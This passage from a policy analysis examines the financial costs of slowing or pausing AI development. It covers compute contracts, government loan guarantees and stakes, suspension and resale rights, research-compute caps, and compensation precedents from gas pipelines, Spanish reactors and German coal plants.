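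Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours, saying that OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said other labs would replace one that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* contrasts these denials with a letter in which OpenAI asked the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees". But OpenAI requested this support to expand the country's industrial capacity, so much of the money could go to companies that make equipment such as transformers. OpenAI would benefit from cheaper or more plentiful equipment, but the government wouldn't be guaranteeing its debts.

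No federal guarantee of OpenAI's compute contracts is publicly known, but the government supports some of the power supply for data centers. In November 2025, it lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, which is due to supply power for Microsoft's data centers. Taxpayers could lose money if Constellation failed to repay the loan, but Constellation could sell the reactor's power elsewhere if Microsoft needed less.

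### Who would pay under a guarantee

Suppose a developer builds a one-gigawatt site for $45 billion and leases it to an AI lab. Without a guarantee, lenders cover 70% of the cost, or $31.5 billion. With a full federal guarantee, they cover 90%, or $40.5 billion. The lab then stops paying rent before the developer has repaid any of the loan, and the site sells for $25 billion.

| Who loses | Without a guarantee | With a full guarantee |
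|---|---|---|
| Developer's shareholders | $13.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Lenders | $6.5 billion | Nothing |
| Taxpayers | Nothing | $15.5 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The guarantee wouldn't reduce the total loss, but taxpayers would bear more than three quarters of it. The guarantee would also encourage more construction, because developers could build more with the same amount of their own money and lenders would have less reason to check whether a lab could pay.

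The guarantee would give lenders less reason to oppose a slowdown, but it would give the Treasury more, because the government would have to consider its own losses when deciding whether to order one. If a one-year ban on training made a default 20 percentage points more likely, it would add $3.1 billion to the expected cost of the guarantee on this site. For ten such guarantees, the increase would be $31 billion.

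A government loan guarantee wouldn't necessarily make stopping cheaper for the lab. The lab would still owe rent to the developer or cloud company, and a government that repaid the lenders could usually recover the money from the borrower. The lab would benefit mainly if lower interest costs had already reduced its rent.

Even without a formal guarantee, investors may lend at lower interest rates if they expect a government bailout. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for one. But a government might break a promise to refuse bailouts if keeping it would threaten many other companies, just as a lab might break a promise to pause.

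### A public stake in OpenAI

Since the backstop dispute, the discussion has shifted from guaranteeing debt to owning shares. In July 2026, OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted other American AI developers to contribute the same share to a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. When TIME later asked Trump about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might." Anthropic had held no such talks as of July, according to a Reuters source.

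A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's $1.25 trillion valuation. If a slowdown cut that valuation by 30%, the government would lose about $19 billion on paper. It has already had a similar loss on its Intel shares, which fell in value from as much as $61 billion to about $41 billion in recent weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The shares were still worth far more than the $8.9 billion the government paid for them.

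The Decoder argues that a government stake in OpenAI would give the government a reason to rescue the company with public money. That risk is real, but the effect on a slowdown would depend on the rights attached to the shares. The government's stake in Intel, for example, gives it no board seat. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the shares of the largest AI companies, with voting rights and board seats, which could let the government order a pause from inside a lab.

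The government could also use its ownership to prevent a company from stopping. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives it a veto over some plant closures. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to halt steel processing at an Illinois plant, reportedly after the administration threatened to use that veto. A similar share in an AI company could make it harder to close a data center, though it might not affect decisions about training.

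### How governments can slow AI down

In late September 2026, several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and security measures. The published commitments don't limit training or compute, but the auditors could make a later slowdown easier to verify if they were allowed to inspect how labs use their chips.

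The same month, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Neither commits them to slower development. But fear of China is Trump's main argument against slowing down, and an agreement both countries could verify would weaken that argument.

A halt on data center approvals in Texas, home to OpenAI's Abilene and Milam County sites, is a more direct way to slow AI development, because developers can't build capacity without permission. Labs could still train at sites already in operation, so the halt would affect the growth of total compute more than research. It also shows that a state can restrict AI investment even after attracting a great deal of it.

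If a government halt delayed a supplier's delivery, the lab wouldn't necessarily be released from its contract. Many construction contracts give the supplier more time when a government causes the delay, in which case the lab would have to wait.

Grid operators have similar power. Nscale is waiting for Norway's state-owned grid company, Statnett, to approve connections for several more large sites, including a one-gigawatt site. Statnett can slow construction without making any decision about AI safety.

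### Do the agreements limit a government or a lab?

No published term in these partnerships prevents a government from regulating AI or requires a lab to keep training. The British and Telangana memorandums are too weak to do either. The full contracts behind Stargate UAE aren't public and could include payments for using too little capacity or leaving early.

A government can change the law even after promising not to, but it may have to pay compensation. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting rules. Congress later abolished those rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the banks for breaking its promise. (The case is unrelated to Lucent's customer Winstar.) Courts don't find such a promise unless the government's contract is clear, so an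 ordinary permit or land grant probably wouldn't be enough.

Foreign investors sometimes have additional protection under international treaties. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants, the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall brought a claim under an energy treaty. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay Vattenfall and three other power companies about €2.4 billion, but still closed the plants. The United States has no comparable investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so state-backed investors from those countries would have a weaker claim if Washington restricted AI training.

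Governments and companies can also put pressure on each other without a binding contract. The United States suspended its technology agreement with Britain over unrelated trade disputes, and OpenAI cited British regulation when it paused Stargate UK. Bill McCluggage, a former British government technology official, told Computer Weekly that the pause might be a way to press for clearer support and policy. A government that badly wants a data center may weaken its rules to get one, even though no agreement requires it to.

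## Ways to make stopping cheaper

A lab can lower its exit costs by negotiating better terms before it signs a contract. A government can lower them later by choosing limits on AI development that keep the chips in use, or by paying part of the costs itself. Most of these remedies shift the cost to someone else, who may refuse to pay.

### Suspension rights

A suspension right would let a lab pause its payments for computing capacity for a set period after a particular event, such as a test showing that a model had become dangerous or a law limiting training. The lab would need this right mainly for capacity that it couldn't use to serve customers.

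The contract would have to name the event that excuses the company from its commitment. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that New York courts read clauses about events outside a company's control narrowly, and excuse the company only if the clause specifically includes what stopped it from performing. Delaware courts have been more willing to enforce broad wording.

The other contracts behind a data center would need matching terms. If Anthropic could suspend its payments to Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, for example, but Fluidstack still owed its landlord full rent, Fluidstack would have to cover the gap.

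One supplier claims the right to take back compute on safety grounds. The morning after Anthropic announced its Colossus deal, Musk wrote that his company could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity", according to the blog sensemaker. It is unclear whether the contract contains this right or who would decide that Anthropic's AI had done harm.

Construction contracts can divide the cost of an interruption in several ways. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, lists extra time only, extra time plus costs, and extra time plus costs after a period in which both sides share the impact. A similar shared period in a compute contract could make short pauses cheaper. If Oracle charged OpenAI half price for the first month of a pause, a two-week pause would cost OpenAI about $1.2 billion instead of $2.3 billion.

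### What a suspension right would cost

Suppose a lab rents capacity for five years at $10 billion a year and wants the right to suspend the contract once, for one year. The supplier needs to earn the same $50 billion on average. If q is the chance that the lab uses the right, and R is what the supplier would earn from other customers that year, the new yearly price P satisfies:

(1 − q) × 5P + q × (4P + R) = 50

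P = (50 − qR) / (5 − q)

| Situation | q | R | New yearly price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | 20% | $9 billion | $10.04 billion | 0.4% |
| Some customers are waiting | 20% | $6 billion | $10.17 billion | 1.7% |
| Every lab pauses at once | 20% | Nothing | $10.42 billion | 4.2% |
| The lab also suspends when demand is weak | 40% | $2 billion | $10.70 billion | 7.0% |

In the second row, the lab would pay about $0.8 billion more over five years for the right to avoid a $10 billion bill. The supplier would also charge for any credit it needed to keep paying its lenders during the suspension.

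The last row shows why a supplier might refuse. A lab runs its own safety tests, so it could claim to have found a danger when it was short of customers. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the finding, and require the lab to stop the same work on all its other chips. The contract could also add the suspended year to its end. The lab would then pay the original price for older chips, which would discourage it from suspending without a good reason.

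Lenders would probably object most to suspension rights in equipment leases, because those deals depend on the lab's rent. Cloud companies with other businesses could bear the risk more easily, but they might not be able to count the suspendable payments in their backlog. A lab might also reject the higher price of a contract with suspension rights, or worry that asking for them would alarm investors who expect fast growth.

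### Shorter terms and smaller stages

A shorter contract lets a lab leave sooner, but the supplier then has to find another customer for older chips. Suppose the supplier needs to collect $50 billion over five years and the lab signs for only two. The supplier could charge the lab $10 billion a year if it expected to rent out the chips at the same price for the remaining three years. It would need to charge $13 billion a year if it expected to get $8 billion a year after the lab left, and $17.5 billion if it expected $5 billion.

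Short terms also make the lab's capacity less secure. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needed its computers back. A notice period written into the contract protects both companies better than a promise.

A lab that builds its own sites could order them in smaller stages. The International Bar Association's *Pop goes the compute?* describes umbrella contracts that set the terms in advance and let the customer order each phase separately, perhaps 20 or 30 megawatts at a time. The customer can pause or change the project if the market or the law changes. Contractors would have to keep workers available for phases that might never be ordered, so they would probably charge more for each phase. Staging helps less with chips, which labs have to order long before they need them.

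Large cloud companies already pay extra for flexibility, according to the newsletter datacenterrichness. It reports that about 1% of wholesale data-center space is vacant and that other tenants have quickly taken the space when someone backed out of a large deal. Suppliers should therefore be able to offer flexibility cheaply, but they have little need to.

### Resale rights

Reselling unwanted capacity lowers a lab's exit cost only if the contract allows it. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that compute contracts often bar customers from transferring them without the supplier's written consent, and typically treat unauthorized transfers as void. Many also treat a change in the customer's ownership as a transfer. A lab that ran out of cash during a pause might therefore need its suppliers' permission to sell itself to a financially stronger company.

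A better contract would let the lab sublet its compute to any customer that met agreed credit and security standards, while the lab remained responsible for the full payment. The supplier would keep its guaranteed income, but it might refuse because the lab would then compete with it for customers. If Google had spare TPUs to rent out, for example, it wouldn't want Anthropic offering the same chips at a discount.

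American gas regulators created a resale right of this kind in the early 1990s, when they allowed local distributors to resell pipeline capacity they had reserved but didn't need, at prices up to a cap. The federal audit office, GAO (1993), warned that the cap could limit how much of their costs the distributors recovered and keep capacity from the buyers who valued it most.

Resale could also defeat the purpose of a pause if a rival used the chips to train the same kind of model. A lab could restrict buyers to running existing models, but it would then have fewer potential buyers and would need a way to check how they used the chips.

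### Capping research compute

A government can also slow AI development without asking suppliers to give up any payments. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero proposes limiting the compute that companies use for research and development. Companies could use the rest of their purchased capacity to serve customers, which would help them pay their bills.

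Calero wants to lengthen what he calls the critical window, the period when AI is advanced enough for safety work to be most useful but not yet dangerous. A six-month pause before that window would delay it without making it longer. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so labs could catch up quickly afterwards and might even pass through the window faster. He calls this stored-up progress an overhang.

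He would therefore slow research throughout the window, using three limits:

- A hard cap on the total research compute each company may use in a year.
- A tax on research compute below the cap, with a rate that rises as a company uses more. Small companies would pay nothing.
- A cap on the compute in any single training run, so that a company couldn't spend its whole allowance on one huge model.

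Calero targets research as a whole because research uses about ten times as much compute as final training runs, although that ratio comes mainly from an estimate for one lab in one year. Most algorithmic improvements also come from this research. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it could manage faster progress safely.

The tax would also discourage labs from filling idle chips with extra training runs, which would otherwise cost them almost nothing.

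### Checking how a lab uses its chips

A regulator would have to know how much of a lab's compute goes to research. Calero suggests starting with the lab's internal records and checking them by subtracting inference from the company's total compute. Anthropic's published accounts allow a rough check of this kind. Subtracting the cost of serving paying customers from Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 leaves about $6.6 billion for research, training and internal use, or $5.9 billion if free access to Claude cost $0.64 billion, Tom's Hardware's highest estimate.

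This estimate assumes that the company labels its work honestly, but a lab could record research as inference. The two can look alike because reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data to train another model use chips in much the same way as answering customers does. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and whose results help its research. He admits that a company could also split itself into several smaller ones to get around the cap, so regulators would have to add related companies together. He wants the separate limit on training because a large training run is harder to disguise.

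### Objections to a research cap

Calero concedes that a cap would hold back the leading companies more than their competitors, who could then catch up. Companies would also keep learning from each other's published research, and the cap on total research would take time to have much effect.

Compute commitments would make the overhang worse. Calero expects a slowdown of several years to reduce demand for chips, which would slow improvements in hardware. But labs have already ordered chips for delivery as late as 2031. The labs would keep receiving these chips during the slowdown and could use them all for research when it ended.

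A research cap could also speed up AI adoption, since labs would cut prices to keep their chips in use. It would therefore do little to prevent job losses. Calero would address those with a separate tax on the use of the most capable models, but that tax would reduce the revenue labs were relying on to pay for their compute.

Suppliers would still be paid under a cap, but the labs might strongly resist it because it would restrict the AI-driven research that thezvi calls Anthropic's core business plan.

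The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that labs agree to a minimum time between major releases and lengthen it by, say, two weeks after each one, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. This limit would be much easier to check because anyone could verify the release dates. Labs could keep using all their chips, but they could also keep training and using new models internally, so the agreement might slow sales more than research.

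### Gas pipelines in the United States

If a lab or its suppliers still couldn't pay for unwanted capacity, a government might have to help divide the loss, as American regulators did for gas pipelines in the 1980s. *Gas Inventory Charges* (1990) reports that the pipelines' take-or-pay contracts seemed to carry little risk until the early 1980s, because the pipelines were taking almost all the gas they had ordered. Anthropic's contracts may look similarly safe while demand for its services exceeds its computing capacity.

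After demand fell, the pipelines and gas producers settled many of their disputes by renegotiating, as the Energy Department paper *Resolving take-or-pay liabilities* describes. Producers told GAO that they received about 20 cents on the dollar in the first settlements. By 1989, the average had risen to 37 cents, according to a survey of pipelines in Oil & Gas Journal's *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure*.

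Federal regulators then decided how much of the settlement costs the pipelines could pass on to their customers. Under a 1987 rule in the eCFR, a pipeline that agreed to carry other companies' gas could absorb 25–50% of the cost, recover an equal amount through a fixed charge on its customers, and recover the rest through a surcharge on gas. For example, if it absorbed $30 million of a $100 million settlement, it could collect $30 million through the fixed charge and $40 million through the surcharge. Tennessee Gas Pipeline proposed to absorb half its costs and recover 41.78% through fixed charges and 8.22% through a surcharge, according to a memorandum attached to a D.C. Circuit ruling.

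The rule led to years of lawsuits. Regulators had based each customer's fixed charge on how far its purchases had fallen in earlier years. An appeals court held that this violated the filed rate doctrine, which stops regulated companies from charging customers more for past service than the published rate (US Department of Justice brief, 1989).

GAO reports that by 1993 the pipelines had incurred about $10 billion in costs, absorbing $3.6 billion and passing $6.4 billion on to customers. Combining those shares with the settlement rates gives a rough split of each dollar the pipelines originally owed. Producers gave up 63–80 cents, customers paid 13–24 cents, and the pipelines' owners paid 7–13 cents. The producers' real loss was smaller, because they could sell the gas to someone else.

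### Spain's unfinished reactors

Spain's government stopped work on five nuclear reactors in 1984, and a law made the decision permanent ten years later. Two reactors at Lemóniz were ready to run, and two at Valdecaballeros were 60% and 70% complete, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Spain*. The fifth was a planned second reactor at Trillo.

The law set the owners' compensation at €4.38 billion for their investments and financing costs. Up to 3.54% of the charges on customers' electricity bills went towards it. According to CNMC's *Acuerdo por el que se aprueba el cálculo de los importes pendientes* (2015), a report by the Spanish regulator, the owners sold their right to the future payments to a special fund in 1996 for €4.28 billion in cash, which they used to pay off debts. The fund borrowed the money from banks and bond investors and repaid it from electricity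 bills. The state guaranteed a minimum payment each year but had to contribute only once, paying €6.5 million for 1999.

The payments ended in October 2015, when the balance reached zero, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 21 de diciembre de 2015* (2016). The World Nuclear Association puts the total at €5.7 billion. CNMC's figures show that net income from selling the abandoned sites' equipment and land reduced the balance by less than €20 million between 1996 and 2014.

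### Germany's lignite plants

Germany has agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion to close power plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, according to Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase out of coal*. LEAG's money covers the extra fixed costs of closing early, support for workers moving to new jobs, and lost profits calculated by a formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*.

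The companies and the government reached their agreement in 2021, but the European Commission had to check that the payments weren't an unfair subsidy. It approved RWE's compensation in December 2023, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023), but didn't approve LEAG's until November 2025. The law firm Linklaters (2025) reports that LEAG's first installment was due at the end of that year. LEAG could wait for the money because it will close its plants between 2028 and 2038, Clean Energy Wire reports.

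### What carries over to chips

A supplier of AI chips couldn't wait as long as LEAG did. If the hardware for one gigawatt costs $30 billion and loses value evenly over five years, it would lose $24 billion of its value in four years. A government would need to agree on a compensation formula before it imposed a slowdown. It could then pay quickly and spread the cost over many years, as Spain did through its fund.

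A lab that stopped development could still use its chips to serve customers, whereas an unfinished reactor was almost worthless. Compensation should therefore cover only the difference between what the lab owes for computing capacity and what it can still earn from it. If a lab owed $10 billion and could still earn $7 billion after operating costs, its loss would be at most $3 billion. A government that paid the full $10 billion would overpay by at least $7 billion.

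A settlement for AI compute commitments would be harder to fund. Pipelines and Spanish power companies could recover costs from regulated customers, most of whom couldn't easily go elsewhere, but Claude users could avoid a surcharge by switching to an open model. Even if nobody switched, a surcharge at Spain's maximum rate of 3.54% would raise only about $2.9 billion a year at Anthropic's October revenue run rate, or 4% of the compute payments Anthropic owes in the following year. Taxpayers would probably have to cover most of any large settlement.

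The gas settlements suggest that compensation might not have to cover the full contract value, because chip suppliers might also accept less than they were owed. But suppliers would have no reason to negotiate if a government promised full compensation in advance.

### Would compensation encourage overcommitment?

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that full compensation can lead landowners to build too much on land the government may later take. A lab that expected compensation for a slowdown could similarly commit to buying too much compute.

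Suppose a lab is considering a $10 billion compute contract. The compute will be worth $11 billion if development continues and $3 billion if the government orders a slowdown, which has a 20% chance of happening.

expected profit without compensation = 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 3 − 10 = −$0.6 billion

expected profit with full compensation = 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 − 10 = $0.8 billion

The lab would sign the contract only if it expected compensation, which would cost taxpayers $1.4 billion on average. It would still sign if it had to bear half the loss, the largest share a pipeline could choose to absorb under the 1987 rule, because it would expect to make $0.1 billion. It would turn the contract down only if it had to bear more than 57% of the loss.

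Under later gas rules, in the early 1990s, regulators let the pipelines pass on all of a further $4.8 billion in estimated costs, most of it for ending or changing supply contracts. State regulators and gas distributors told GAO that pipelines expecting full repayment would have little reason to keep those costs down.

In 1982, regulators had announced a preventive rule that generally barred pipelines from earning a return from customers on advance payments under new contracts that required the pipeline to pay for more than 75% of the gas a producer could deliver. A government could similarly rule out compensation for AI contracts with very high minimum payments. Labs would have a reason to negotiate lower minimums, although suppliers would probably charge more per unit.

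A government could also limit compensation to contracts signed before a certain date. The date would have to be in the past, because labs would otherwise rush to sign before it. Compensation for old contracts can't change decisions labs have already made, but it could lead them to expect compensation for future contracts too.

Compensation for voluntary pauses would be the easiest kind to abuse. A lab with more compute than it needs could report a worrying test result and ask taxpayers to cover its bills. The government could avoid this by paying only for slowdowns it ordered, but a lab that stopped on its own would then have to rely on its cash and whatever suspension rights it had negotiated.
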